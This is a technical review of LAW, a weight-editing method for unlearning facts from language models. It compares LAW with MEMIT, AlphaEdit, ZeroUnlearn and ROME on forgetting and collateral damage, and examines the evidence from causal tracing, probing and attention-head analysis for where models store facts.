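LAW did less well on the CounterFactual paraphrases. GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell from 46.3% to 12.7%, and GPT-J's from 50.6% to 14.9%. The models had failed about half of these questions before unlearning, so the fair comparison is with their starting scores. Both kept over a quarter of their starting accuracy, whereas with the original wording only about a tenth of the facts or fewer survived. LAW's edit evidently depends to some extent on the wording, at least on this dataset.

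Damage to other knowledge is harder to judge because GPT-2 XL scored low even before any edit. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 unrelated facts from Wikipedia, where its QA-F1 was 0.085 at the start and 0.074 after LAW washed Wiki-Latest from the model. That drop looks like almost no damage, but the model had little measured knowledge to lose.

The drop of 0.011 could be noise, but it could also mean that the model lost a substantial share of the unrelated facts it had learned. Wang and colleagues did not restrict the 1,000 facts to those the model had learned. If they resemble Wiki-Latest, GPT-2 XL had learned about 80 of them. Learned facts in Wiki-Latest score about 0.37 each, so these 80 would contribute about 0.03 to the average, and the rest would come from wrong answers that share a word with the right one. By this rough estimate, the drop is over a third of the learned facts'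 contribution.

QA-F1 also penalises extra words, which could hide losses. "Norway" followed by eight unnecessary words scores much lower than "Norway" alone. After LAW washed Wiki-Latest from GPT-2 XL, 19% of the facts in the forget set survived and the average score was 0.17. That is up to 0.9 per surviving fact, compared with 0.37 before. Presumably the edited model often stops right after its answer. This may also be why washing zsRE with MEMIT raised the score on unrelated facts from 0.085 to 0.091, although it taught the model nothing about them.

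Scores on the neighbourhood prompts had even less room to drop. These prompts resemble the washed ones but concern other facts, so they should be good at revealing collateral damage. Before washing, GPT-2 XL's QA-F1 on them was 0.015 for zsRE and 0.063 for CounterFactual. After washing with LAW, the scores were 0.014 and 0.073.

The test of mathematical reasoning has the same weakness, because neither model solved enough problems before editing to show whether washing damages this ability. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-2 XL solved 2.1% before any edit and GPT-J solved 4.3%. After LAW, the scores were between 2.0% and 2.1% for GPT-2 XL and between 3.8% and 3.9% for GPT-J. With standard errors of about half a percentage point, these results are compatible with no damage to either model, but also with a noticeable loss in GPT-J.

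Perplexity on ordinary web text is a more sensitive measure. Washing Wiki-Latest with LAW raised GPT-2 XL's log perplexity from 2.66 to 2.75 and GPT-J's from 2.31 to 2.42. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself rose by 9% and 12%. For GPT-J, that is about twice the rise after MEMIT. The edited models still write fluently, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but LAW's extra deletions make them somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

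All of these tests are based on what the model writes or how well it predicts text. Wang and colleagues did not train probes on the internal states or run a relearning test, so their results cannot show whether LAW removes facts or only suppresses them. They also did not test newer models, because LAW builds on MEMIT's code and they couldn't get MEMIT to work well on Llama-2-7B.

### Wrong answers after washing

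A washed model doesn't indicate that a fact has been removed; it outputs something else instead. Wang and colleagues give examples from GPT-2 XL washed with LAW. The model answered "Denmark" to a citizenship question whose correct answer was Norway, and "None" to a question about a fictional universe. It completed "Yago Fernando da Silva speaks and writes" with "iban chat" instead of "in Portuguese".

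A wrong answer such as "Denmark" is arguably worse than no answer, particularly if the forget set contains facts about private people. Wang and colleagues reply that LAW is meant to disrupt the model's confidence in the right answer, and that instruction tuning could afterwards teach the model to say "I don't know", but they did not try this. The tuning would also have to avoid making the model refuse questions it can still answer, which isn't guaranteed when the only sign of an unlearned fact is that the model is less sure of it.

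*Editing as Unlearning* addresses the problem during the edit, when the choice of refusal matters. A model edited to give a generic refusal from a list answered "Who wrote 'Pride and Prejudice'?" with "204 years ago." Li, Wang and colleagues therefore had the model first write a refusal for each question that mentioned its subject, then used that refusal as the new answer. When twenty people rated the results for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating with AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT, rose by only 0.13.

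### AlphaEdit's null-space constraint

*AlphaEdit* (Fang et al., 2025) appears in three of the four later papers. It is designed to cause no disturbance to the knowledge meant to be preserved, while LAW only limits the disturbance to ordinary text.

Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys whose outputs should stay the same. AlphaEdit multiplies the weight update by a projection $P$ with $PK_0=0$. The edited matrix then returns

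$$(W_0+\Delta P)K_0=W_0K_0+\Delta PK_0=W_0K_0,$$

so the outputs for the preserved keys do not change, whatever $\Delta$ is. $P$ keeps only the part of a key that lies at right angles to all the preserved keys. These directions form the null space that gives the method its name.

Lin and colleagues use the same kind of constraint in the gradient-based version of ZeroUnlearn. To compute it, they form a matrix $U'$ whose columns are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ with eigenvalue zero, and set $P=U'U'^T$. With keys from 100,000 texts, there may be few or no eigenvalues of exactly zero. A practical version has to treat very small ones as zero, which makes the guarantee approximate.

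In the earlier two-key example, if the Windows key is $(0.8,\,-0.6)$, it is at right angles to the ChatGPT key $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so an editor can change the ChatGPT fact freely without affecting the Windows fact. If the Windows key is $(0.8,\,0.6)$ instead, the edit can only use the direction $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, and the ChatGPT key has a component of just 0.28 along it. The edit must then be about 3.6 times as large to have the same effect, and it will change the output for any unprotected key in that direction by correspondingly more.

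The trade-off seems worthwhile for ordinary editing. Fang and colleagues report that adding the projection, which takes one line of code, improved most methods of this family by an average of 36.7% across Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

The method suits unlearning less well because, as with MEMIT's formula, the keys it protects may well include those of the facts to be deleted. If $K_0$ comes from Wikipedia and the forget set is about a film star, some of the protected text is probably about that film star too. In the extreme case, where a washed key lies entirely within the protected directions, $P$ maps it to zero, so no edit can change its output.

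The later papers disagree about whether this happens. The table compares MEMIT and AlphaEdit as tested in *Editing as Unlearning* (the Llama-2 rows), by Han and colleagues (Llama 3) and by Lin and colleagues (Llama 3.2). Scores are percentages, but each paper uses its own measure, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Facts scored | Before | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
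| Llama-2-7B, 40 general facts | To forget | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| | To keep | 82 | 1 | 69 |
| Llama-3-8B, one person at a time | To forget | 79.6 | 26.6 | 58.1 |
| | To keep | 90.7 | 76.4 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1,000 CounterFactual facts | To forget | 22.1 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| | To keep | 20.6 | 17.8 | 15.7 |

Han and colleagues deleted facts about 100 well-known people, using a separate edited model for each person, and AlphaEdit left almost three quarters of the original score. That is what one would expect if the projection protected the forget set from deletion. But Lin and colleagues found the reverse, with AlphaEdit removing far more than MEMIT. Overlap between the forget set and the protected text therefore can't fully explain the results, and differences in settings, such as the cutoff for small eigenvalues, may matter as much.

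MEMIT collapsed on Llama-2-7B after 40 facts, although it deleted thousands of facts from GPT-2 XL with little damage. *Editing as Unlearning* attributes the collapse to long runs of edits, which change the weights too much. Its remedy is to merge several questions into one and give them a single refusal. Merging 80 questions in groups of five left only 16 edits. MEMIT then reached 1.63 on a combined score where 1 means a useless or unedited model and 2 is perfect. This was about the same as AlphaEdit and slightly above the best training-based method. How facts are presented to an editor can evidently matter more than the choice of editor.

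AlphaEdit did worse on facts that a model had learned recently. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 400 questions about invented contracts and then deleted 20 of them. AlphaEdit cut the score on those 20 from 100% to 5%, but it also cut the score on the rest from 100% to 25%. The researchers suggest that models may store fine-tuned knowledge differently from pre-trained knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the protected keys came from general text, in which the invented contracts never appeared.

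### Harder questions

LAW's accuracy test has the model complete a sentence. Han and colleagues put their questions in eleven forms, and the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B varied widely between them. The score on simple questions fell from 71.8% to 15.9%, while the score on multiple-choice questions rose from 75.9% to 81.8%.

It seems unlikely that a model could do this without still having most of the facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the multiple-choice score fell from 81.1% to 54.0%, again far above the 16.3% on simple questions. Han and colleagues' own method, which makes the edits for one person consistent, did better, with 30.0% on multiple choice and 9.2% on simple questions in Llama-3-8B. Nobody has tested a model washed with LAW on multiple-choice questions. Because LAW starts from MEMIT's edit, this would be an easy and informative test.

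Han and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. A higher score means the text is less familiar to the model. Their method raised the score for passages about the target person from 227 to 275, while MEMIT raised it only to 243. With their method, the score for other passages stayed at 230. The model therefore became worse at predicting the target passages as well as at answering questions about them, though both tests measure the model's output.

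Han and colleagues also tested reading keys at the last token of the prompt, as LAW does, instead of the last token of the subject, which they normally use. With this change, Llama-3-8B forgot slightly less (a score of 14.2% instead of 12.9%) and kept slightly less of its related knowledge (51.4% instead of 53.5%). The differences are small, and LAW's objective might respond differently, but these results give no support to LAW's choice.

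Lin and colleagues measure forgetting by the average probability of the old answer, so a fact can count as partly present even if the model would give a different answer. When they used the gradient-based ZeroUnlearn to remove 1,000 CounterFactual facts from Llama-3.2-3B, this probability fell from 22.1% to zero, though it was still 5.1% with paraphrased prompts. On zsRE, the same method lowered it only from 33.8% to 25.3%, and MEMIT lowered it only to 29.8%.

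These figures are very different from LAW's 0.5% on zsRE, but they aren't directly comparable because the models, facts and measures also differ. LAW's test counts a fact as forgotten if the answer doesn't appear in the model's first ten output tokens, even if it is still a close second choice.

Lin and colleagues also plotted the outputs of one edited MLP layer in two dimensions. ZeroUnlearn had moved the outputs for the washed prompts well away from the originals, while the outputs from MEMIT and AlphaEdit still overlapped with the originals. This confirms that ZeroUnlearn changes the layer more, but a larger change doesn't prove that a fact has been removed, as the doubly subtracted ChatGPT fact illustrated.

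### Damage to nearby facts

The newer models can answer more factual questions, so these papers could detect collateral damage that LAW's tests probably could not, and they found a good deal of it. After Han and colleagues' method was applied to Llama-3-8B, the model's score on facts closely related to the person whose facts were deleted fell from 90.7% to 72.2%, while its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

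When Han and colleagues deleted five people one after another from the same model, scores also fell for people they had not yet deleted. The score for Jackie Chan fell from 81% to 57% after they had deleted two others, one of them Bruce Lee. After they deleted Chan too, the score for the fourth person on the list had dropped from 85% to 26%. The earlier deletions did hold, as Han and colleagues stress, but the same results suggest that unlearning a long forget set could also damage what the model knows about many related people.

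Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern on Llama-3.2-3B. After the gradient-based ZeroUnlearn deleted 1,000 CounterFactual facts, accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.4%, while perplexity rose only from 12.9 to 13.1. Near-normal perplexity is therefore weak evidence that an edit has spared other facts, and it is part of the main evidence Wang and colleagues offer for LAW.

### Comparison with a retrained model

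*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) compares edited models with one that never saw the forget set, which none of the tests so far does. It uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. Since these authors don't exist, a model's information about them can only come from fine-tuning. A second model fine-tuned on only 90% of the questions therefore shows what perfect unlearning of the other 10% would look like.

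For each question, the evaluation computes how likely each model finds the right answer relative to wrong ones, then tests whether the two models' ratios are distributed differently. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass. ROME, the only one of the three editors tested that directly rewrites an existing MLP output matrix, passed with a p-value of 0.12 when the new answer to every question was "dummy". None of the training-based methods passed.

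But the edited model was nearly useless. Its utility score, which covers the remaining authors and general knowledge, was 0.15, compared with 0.61 for the retrained model, and it answered a question about an author's genre by repeating "dummy". When Hossain and Kagal used full sentences as the new answers, ROME's output was gibberish. A high p-value here means only that the test found no clear difference in one kind of ratio, and a model can achieve that without behaving like the retrained model in any way a user would notice.

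## What does LAW assume about where facts are stored, and what supports it?

LAW assumes that facts are stored in the matrices it changes. This theory is the reason to hope that LAW removes a fact and doesn't merely block the answer. Wang and colleagues take the theory from the papers on ROME and MEMIT. Most of the evidence for it comes from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are also the models they applied LAW to. This evidence supports some parts of the theory much better than others.

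### Five claims in one assumption

LAW's assumption about storage combines five claims:

1. MLP weights hold more of a model's facts than attention weights do. Wang and colleagues write that "the factual knowledge is mostly stored in the MLP layers".
2. A known band of layers holds them. LAW "first identifies the relevant subset of parameters" and changes only those.
3. Each fact answers to one key. LAW takes it from the hidden state "corresponding to the last token" of the prompt.
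4. Disturbing the matrix's output for that key deletes the fact. LAW's objective "aims to disrupt the outputs significantly" for the washed keys.
5. An edit can separate facts from reasoning within the same matrix. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the two are "disentanglable".

The LAW paper says that Meng and colleagues "hypothesized and verified" that MLP layers store facts. Their ROME paper concludes more cautiously that the results confirm "an important role" for these layers in storing facts, which leaves open the possibility that other layers play one too.

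Wang and colleagues argue that the washed model's answer becomes arbitrary because the erased knowledge is "no longer accessible", but this would be equally true of a fact that was suppressed rather than deleted.

Changing $W_{out}$ lowered reasoning scores in the LAW experiments, so the researchers propose that "MLP layers are critical for both knowledge storage and reasoning processes". They hope that, among the keys and values, "some are dedicated to reasoning, others to knowledge, and some to both", but leave it to future work to find out how far this is true.

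### Causal tracing on one prompt

Early evidence that MLP layers work as memories comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. As Ko, Jang and colleagues summarise it in *Where Identity Lives* (2026), early layers handle surface patterns in the text and later layers handle more abstract ones. This suggests that MLP layers work as memories, but a neuron that responds to a pattern of words doesn't necessarily store a fact about ChatGPT.

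Causal tracing tests facts directly. Meng and colleagues demonstrate it on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record every internal state.
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
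3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one position and layer replace the internal state with the one from the normal run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third step, the restored state carries information that the model needs for its answer. The size of the recovery is the state's indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

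Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points of that loss. This is more surprising than recovery from a state near the end of the computation, where the model makes its prediction, because this state is in the middle of the network and, for most prompts, several tokens before the answer.

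The residual stream mixes the outputs of attention and MLP layers, so Meng and colleagues also restored each kind of output separately. They restored the outputs of about ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

This comparison is the main evidence for preferring MLP layers, but it holds only at that token. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs raised the probability to 16.5%, a recovery of about 8 points, which is more than the MLP layers achieved at the subject. To explain this, Meng and colleagues propose that attention copies the answer forward after the MLP layers have retrieved it.

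A further experiment supports the first half of that explanation. The researchers froze the MLP outputs at the last subject token at their noisy values, then restored a clean state from some layer. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring states from higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention caused no such change. So the middle MLP layers have to process clean information about the subject's name before it can have an effect.

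The MEMIT paper repeats the experiment on GPT-J with 501 facts. Freezing the MLP outputs made a large difference up to about layer 8, so Meng and colleagues chose to edit layers 3 to 8. Attention also had a strong effect in GPT-J's earliest layers at the last subject token. But freezing attention barely changed the results, so they think those layers probably assemble the subject's name from its tokens.

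These are averages, and individual facts can differ quite a bit from them. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" hardly mattered. For some prompts, restoring a run of MLP outputs within the subject's name never recovered the answer. A band of layers and a token position that suit the average fact may therefore miss some facts in a large forget set.

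### What successful edits show

If an MLP matrix works as a memory, changing one of its associations should change the corresponding fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME on GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 false statements. After the edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits.

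Ordinary fine-tuning did much more damage to related subjects, where the score fell to 40.4%. But the fine-tuning baseline also changed only an MLP output matrix. The comparison therefore shows that ROME is a better way to change such a matrix, but it doesn't test whether facts are stored there rather than in attention.

Other experiments do compare locations. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. Generalisation to other wordings peaked at layer 18, close to the layers causal tracing had identified. For MEMIT on GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that editing attention layers or late MLP layers worked considerably worse than editing layers 3 to 8.

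MEMIT's success at scale also suggests that the associative-memory model is useful. After MEMIT wrote 10,000 false statements into GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of the paraphrases. The score on related subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%, so the edits also affected those subjects somewhat.

This supports LAW less than it supports MEMIT, because writing a fact is easier than deleting one. If editing layer 5 makes a model name Google as the developer of ChatGPT, then layer 5 can store who developed ChatGPT. But the original answer, "OpenAI", may have been stored elsewhere and may still be in the model.

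Meng and colleagues conjecture that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a method for editing facts can use any of these layers. Unlearning with LAW is harder because it requires finding the layer or layers where training stored the fact.

### How the answer reaches the last token

Causal tracing suggests that something important happens at the subject of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) investigated how the answer gets from there to the end of the prompt. The study used about 1,200 questions each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

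They first blocked attention from the last position to the subject, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so the last position apparently receives "is owned by" first and information about Beats Music later.

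They next examined what the subject's position contains before attention reads it. They multiplied its residual stream by the model's final matrix, as if the model were about to predict a word there, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark".

Geva and colleagues measured this across many subjects by counting how many of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the last subject token. For the average of the subject's initial token vectors, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the models must add most of these associations as they run.

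They then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP or attention layers at that position to zero. Early MLP layers were the main source of the added associations. Geva and colleagues call this stage enrichment. In the next stage, extraction, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) use the relation to pick the right attribute from the enriched subject. The researchers observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

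For the prompt "ChatGPT is developed by", early MLP layers would add associations such as "OpenAI" and "chatbot" at the "ChatGPT" position. A later attention layer would then select "OpenAI" at "by". This is good support for the claim that MLP layers contribute facts. But attention also does more than copy, since Geva and colleagues found that the heads that extract the answer often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights.

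Wikipedia overlap is a loose measure of knowledge because it counts related words, such as "armor" for Iron Man, even when they don't answer the question being asked. It shows that related words accumulate at the subject's position, but not that the particular answer is among them.

A narrower dataset avoids this problem. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. As *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) describes that work, some components combine the tokens of the athlete's name, others look up the sport, and later ones extract it for the answer. The dataset covers 1,567 athletes and three sports: basketball, baseball and football.

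Guo and colleagues repeated a key result on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport from the model's internal activations. Over certain layers the probe's accuracy rose rapidly, and they treated the MLP layers in that range as the place of fact lookup. (Whether unlearning works better when it targets these layers is a separate question.)

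The probes show at which layers the sport becomes readable, but can't by themselves identify which weights supplied it, because attention layers also add to the residual stream in that range. With only three possible answers, a probe could also get some right from clues in the names.

The probing method doesn't extend to CounterFactual because the dataset's answers are too varied. For this dataset, Guo and colleagues first identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then looked for MLP layers that influence the answer through those components. They also note that different facts in the dataset can be stored in different parts of a model.

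### Which results hold in newer models?

Researchers have since repeated several of these experiments. Agrawal and Huang (2025) ran causal tracing on OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters for an unlearning competition. They found that the MLPs in the first six layers (0 to 5) were critical for linking subjects to attributes.

Ko and colleagues traced facts about individual people in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. When the question named the person, the MLP effect peaked at the name, in layers 0 to 5. The attention effect peaked at the final token, in middle to late layers. This broadly matches the pattern in GPT-2 XL, though Ko and colleagues had taught LLaVA these facts by fine-tuning.

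| Finding | First models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring MLP outputs at the subject helps restore the answer | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX (2022) | OLMo 1B and 7B (Agrawal and Huang); LLaVA-1.5-7B (Ko and colleagues) |
| MLP layers enrich the subject and attention extracts the answer | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J (2023) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, in part (Ko and colleagues) |
| An athlete's sport becomes readable over a few layers | Pythia 2.8B (2023) | Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B (Guo and colleagues) |

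So the importance of MLP layers at the subject isn't limited to GPT-2. The newer tests still use fairly small models from before 2025, even when the papers are recent. The detailed account of extraction, including the links in the attention heads' weights, is based on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Ko and colleagues also tried their unlearning method on two Qwen models from 2025, but a successful edit supports the assumption only indirectly, as MEMIT does.

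The band of layers varies from model to model. It was centred on the middle layers in GPT-2 XL, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, and layers 0 to 5 in OLMo. LAW therefore can't reuse one model's list of layers for another. Wang and colleagues considered a poor choice of layers as one possible explanation for their trouble with Llama-2-7B.

Further training to follow instructions may matter less. Most people use models that have had this training, whereas GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had only basic pre-training. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) cites Du and colleagues (2025), who found that the locations of factual knowledge stay largely the same after this training. If so, a company could locate facts in the base model and expect the result to hold roughly for the chatbot built on it.

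### Facts and reasoning in the same matrix

The evidence that facts can be separated from reasoning comes mainly from LAW's own results. GPT-2 XL lost most of the Wiki-Latest facts it could previously recall but little of its reasoning score, so some separation must be possible, at least for the tasks in that score.

In a related measurement involving vision, Ko and colleagues asked questions about each person that need stored knowledge, such as where the person lives, and questions that the person's photograph answers, such as their hair colour. For every weight, they averaged the squared gradient of the answer's log-probability over the questions. A large value means a small change to the weight would strongly affect the answers.

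This gives one list of numbers for stored facts and another for visual questions. The cosine similarity between the lists is high if the same weights matter for both. It was lowest in the language model's MLP layers, next lowest in its attention layers, and higher in the parts that process images.

The result suggests that deleting facts from MLP layers is comparatively unlikely to harm vision. It is only loosely relevant to LAW, because reading hair colour from a photograph is very different from solving a word problem. Low overlap between weights also doesn't show that the keys for the two tasks point in different directions, which LAW requires.

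### One fact, several keys

LAW assigns one key to each prompt in the forget set. The papers on ROME and MEMIT suggest that one fact can have more than one key. Meng and colleagues point out that an editing method has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", because the two sentences have different subjects.

The LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome?* shows the consequence for a model that ROME had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit took effect only if the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the model gave directions past the Colosseum, but it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum" rather than "Eiffel Tower".

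Washing "ChatGPT is developed by" may therefore leave the model's completions of "The company that developed ChatGPT is" and "OpenAI's best-known product is" largely unchanged. The second prompt doesn't contain the original subject, ChatGPT. Someone could add more prompts to the forget set, but would have to think of them first.

Ko and colleagues found a similar split between names and faces. When a photograph replaced the name, the MLP effect peaked in layers 7 to 12, which had little overlap with the band for names. So the model could use different layers to reach the same fact, depending on whether the question identified the person by name or by photograph.

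### Which token does LAW read?

The tracing evidence and MEMIT's default keys both concern the last token of the subject, "ChatGPT". Wang and colleagues say that LAW reads its keys at "by" instead. The released code builds on MEMIT's, but code for this family of editors often has an option for either position, so this doesn't show which one the released code uses. The README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, names a settings file for each model but doesn't mention the token.

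The matrix itself has no position. An MLP layer uses the same $W_{out}$ at "ChatGPT" and at "by", so LAW could be editing the right matrix with the wrong key. Suppose the key at "ChatGPT" is $k_s=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and the key at "by" is $k_b=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. An edit of the form $\Delta=a\,k_b^T$ changes the output at "by" by $a$, but

$$\Delta k_s=a\,(k_b^Tk_s)=0.$$

The layer would still add its usual information about OpenAI at "ChatGPT". The edit might make the model lose the answer later on, but it would leave the stored association unchanged. Real keys are unlikely to be exactly at right angles, so an actual edit would probably disturb both outputs somewhat.

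The edited layers may also come too early. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, the most important subject information reached the last position in the middle and upper layers. If LAW keeps MEMIT's choice of layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J's 28 layers, the key at "by" may contain little about ChatGPT when it reaches the edited matrices.

In that case, the keys for "ChatGPT is developed by" and "Windows is developed by" would be nearly the same, so an edit that disturbed one would disturb the other. LAW might then delete facts by damaging a whole relation. LAW's neighbourhood tests were not sensitive enough to detect this. The score on 1,000 unrelated facts didn't change after LAW washed the zsRE facts from GPT-2 XL, which is weak evidence against widespread damage.

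A smaller amount of information about the subject may also reach "by" earlier, since the blocking experiment shows only where the transfer matters most. Comparing the keys of many prompts that share a relation would show how much the early keys depend on the subject.

LAW starts from a MEMIT edit, which makes the final edit harder to interpret. If the MEMIT stage takes its keys from "ChatGPT" and the later search takes them from "by", the final edit mixes changes aimed at two different positions. The poor results from a random start could then have another explanation, which is that no step targets the subject's key without MEMIT's edit.

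The code may instead read both sets of keys at the subject, which would contradict the paper. LAW would then match the tracing evidence better. But every other question about ChatGPT would share the same key, and LAW's objective has no term to protect the answers to those questions. Washing one fact about a subject could therefore damage many others.

Direct comparisons of token positions offer little support for using "by" in LAW. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, moving the edit to tokens after the subject hurt generalisation, specificity or both. Han and colleagues found only a small disadvantage in reading keys at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3-8B. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (anshitag, 2023) adapts MEMIT to edit common-sense judgements in GPT-2 at the subject, verb or object, so the best position may depend on the kind of statement.

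### Restoring an answer and storing a fact

Even if LAW reads the right token, causal tracing can't establish that the restored layers store the fact. The noise hides which landmark the prompt is about, so restoring any state that identifies the Space Needle could bring back "Seattle", even if the link between the landmark and the city is stored in a later layer's weights.

Freezing the MLP outputs shows that MLP layers must process the subject's name before the model can answer, but not what that processing does. The layers might be retrieving "Seattle", or they might be combining "Space" and "Needle" into a single landmark, a step that the athlete study treats separately from looking up the fact. The enrichment experiments make retrieval more plausible, because words related to the subject appear at the same position.

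Tracing also can't show that a fact is stored *only* in the layers it identifies. For example, two MLP layers could each add 1.5 to the score of "Seattle", in a model that answers "Seattle" whenever the total exceeds 1. Adding noise to the subject would reduce both contributions to zero. Restoring either layer would bring the answer back, so tracing would correctly find that each one matters. But deleting the fact from the first layer would leave a score of 1.5, and the model would still answer "Seattle".

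Editing a fact can work even if a second copy of it remains, because the edit can add enough of a new answer to outweigh that copy, but any remaining copy matters when the goal is deletion. Ko and colleagues similarly point out that a layer that tracing identifies as important may only pass on information from elsewhere. They test where facts are stored by moving weights between models.

They started with two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one fine-tuned on facts about individuals and one not. They copied the MLP weights from the fine-tuned model into the other and measured how much more likely the correct answers became. Copying the MLP weights alone produced about 80% of the gain from copying both MLP and attention weights. Layers 8 to 15 contributed the most, and they overlap with the layers that tracing had identified for faces.

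This is better evidence of storage than restoring a state, because the receiving model had never trained on these facts. Some of the gain might come from learning how the answers are usually phrased, since the measure is the log-probability of the whole answer. Facts learned in fine-tuning may also be stored in different weights from the pre-training facts that LAW is meant to unlearn.

Copying only the attention weights produced 58% of the full gain. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so Ko and colleagues conclude that attention holds a smaller share of the information, which partly overlaps with what the MLP layers hold. Their result supports the claim that MLP weights hold more of these facts than attention weights do, but it also means that an edit confined to MLP layers could leave much of the information in the attention weights.

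## Are facts also stored elsewhere, or mixed with other abilities?

Some attention weights also hold facts, and the same fact can depend on different weights when the wording of the question changes. MLP layers still look like the main store in most of the models tested. Updating only those layers may be enough for LAW to change a model's answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the facts are gone. There is much less evidence on whether facts can be separated from reasoning inside an MLP matrix, and the best experiment on such mixing compares biology with other topics rather than facts with reasoning.

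### Attention heads that hold facts

When the last token, "by", attends to "ChatGPT", each attention head multiplies the vector at "ChatGPT" by its own matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at "by". If early MLP layers have already made "OpenAI" prominent in that vector, the head only needs to copy it. But the matrix could also do the lookup itself, turning a vector for "ChatGPT" into one for "OpenAI".

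Geva and colleagues found signs of lookup in the attention layers. They recorded an extraction event whenever the top-scoring token in an attention layer's output at the last position matched the model's final answer. In the subject's vector, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. So the subject's vector already favoured the answer, but attention still had to select it from hundreds of other candidates.

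They then looked for facts in the heads' weights. If $W_{VO}$ is a head's matrix and the columns of $E$ are the initial vectors of all the tokens, then

$$G=E^TW_{VO}E$$

scores every pair of tokens. A high score in the row for "ChatGPT" and the column for "OpenAI" means that the head maps the first to the second. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the right answer among the ten highest scores for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the busiest heads held hundreds of them. LAW changes none of these weights.

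A link between two tokens is not quite a fact, since everyone called Michael shares the row for "Michael". The scores are also approximate, because a head receives the enriched vector, not the initial one. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers the subject's less enriched vector from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Deleting facts from early MLP layers should therefore weaken extraction by these heads, though perhaps not stop it.

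Attention may matter more in Qwen models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used causal tracing to study 17 models, with 100 facts that each model knew. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLP layers had the largest effect at the tokens naming the subject. In Qwen2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers also had a large effect.

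Their other tests gave conflicting results. In one, they restored a clean state but kept the most influential layer's output corrupted. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this cut the recovery by 84% for the MLP layer and by only 8% for the attention layer. In another, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token to zero and counted how many related words the model still produced. Blocking early attention substantially reduced that count in Qwen.

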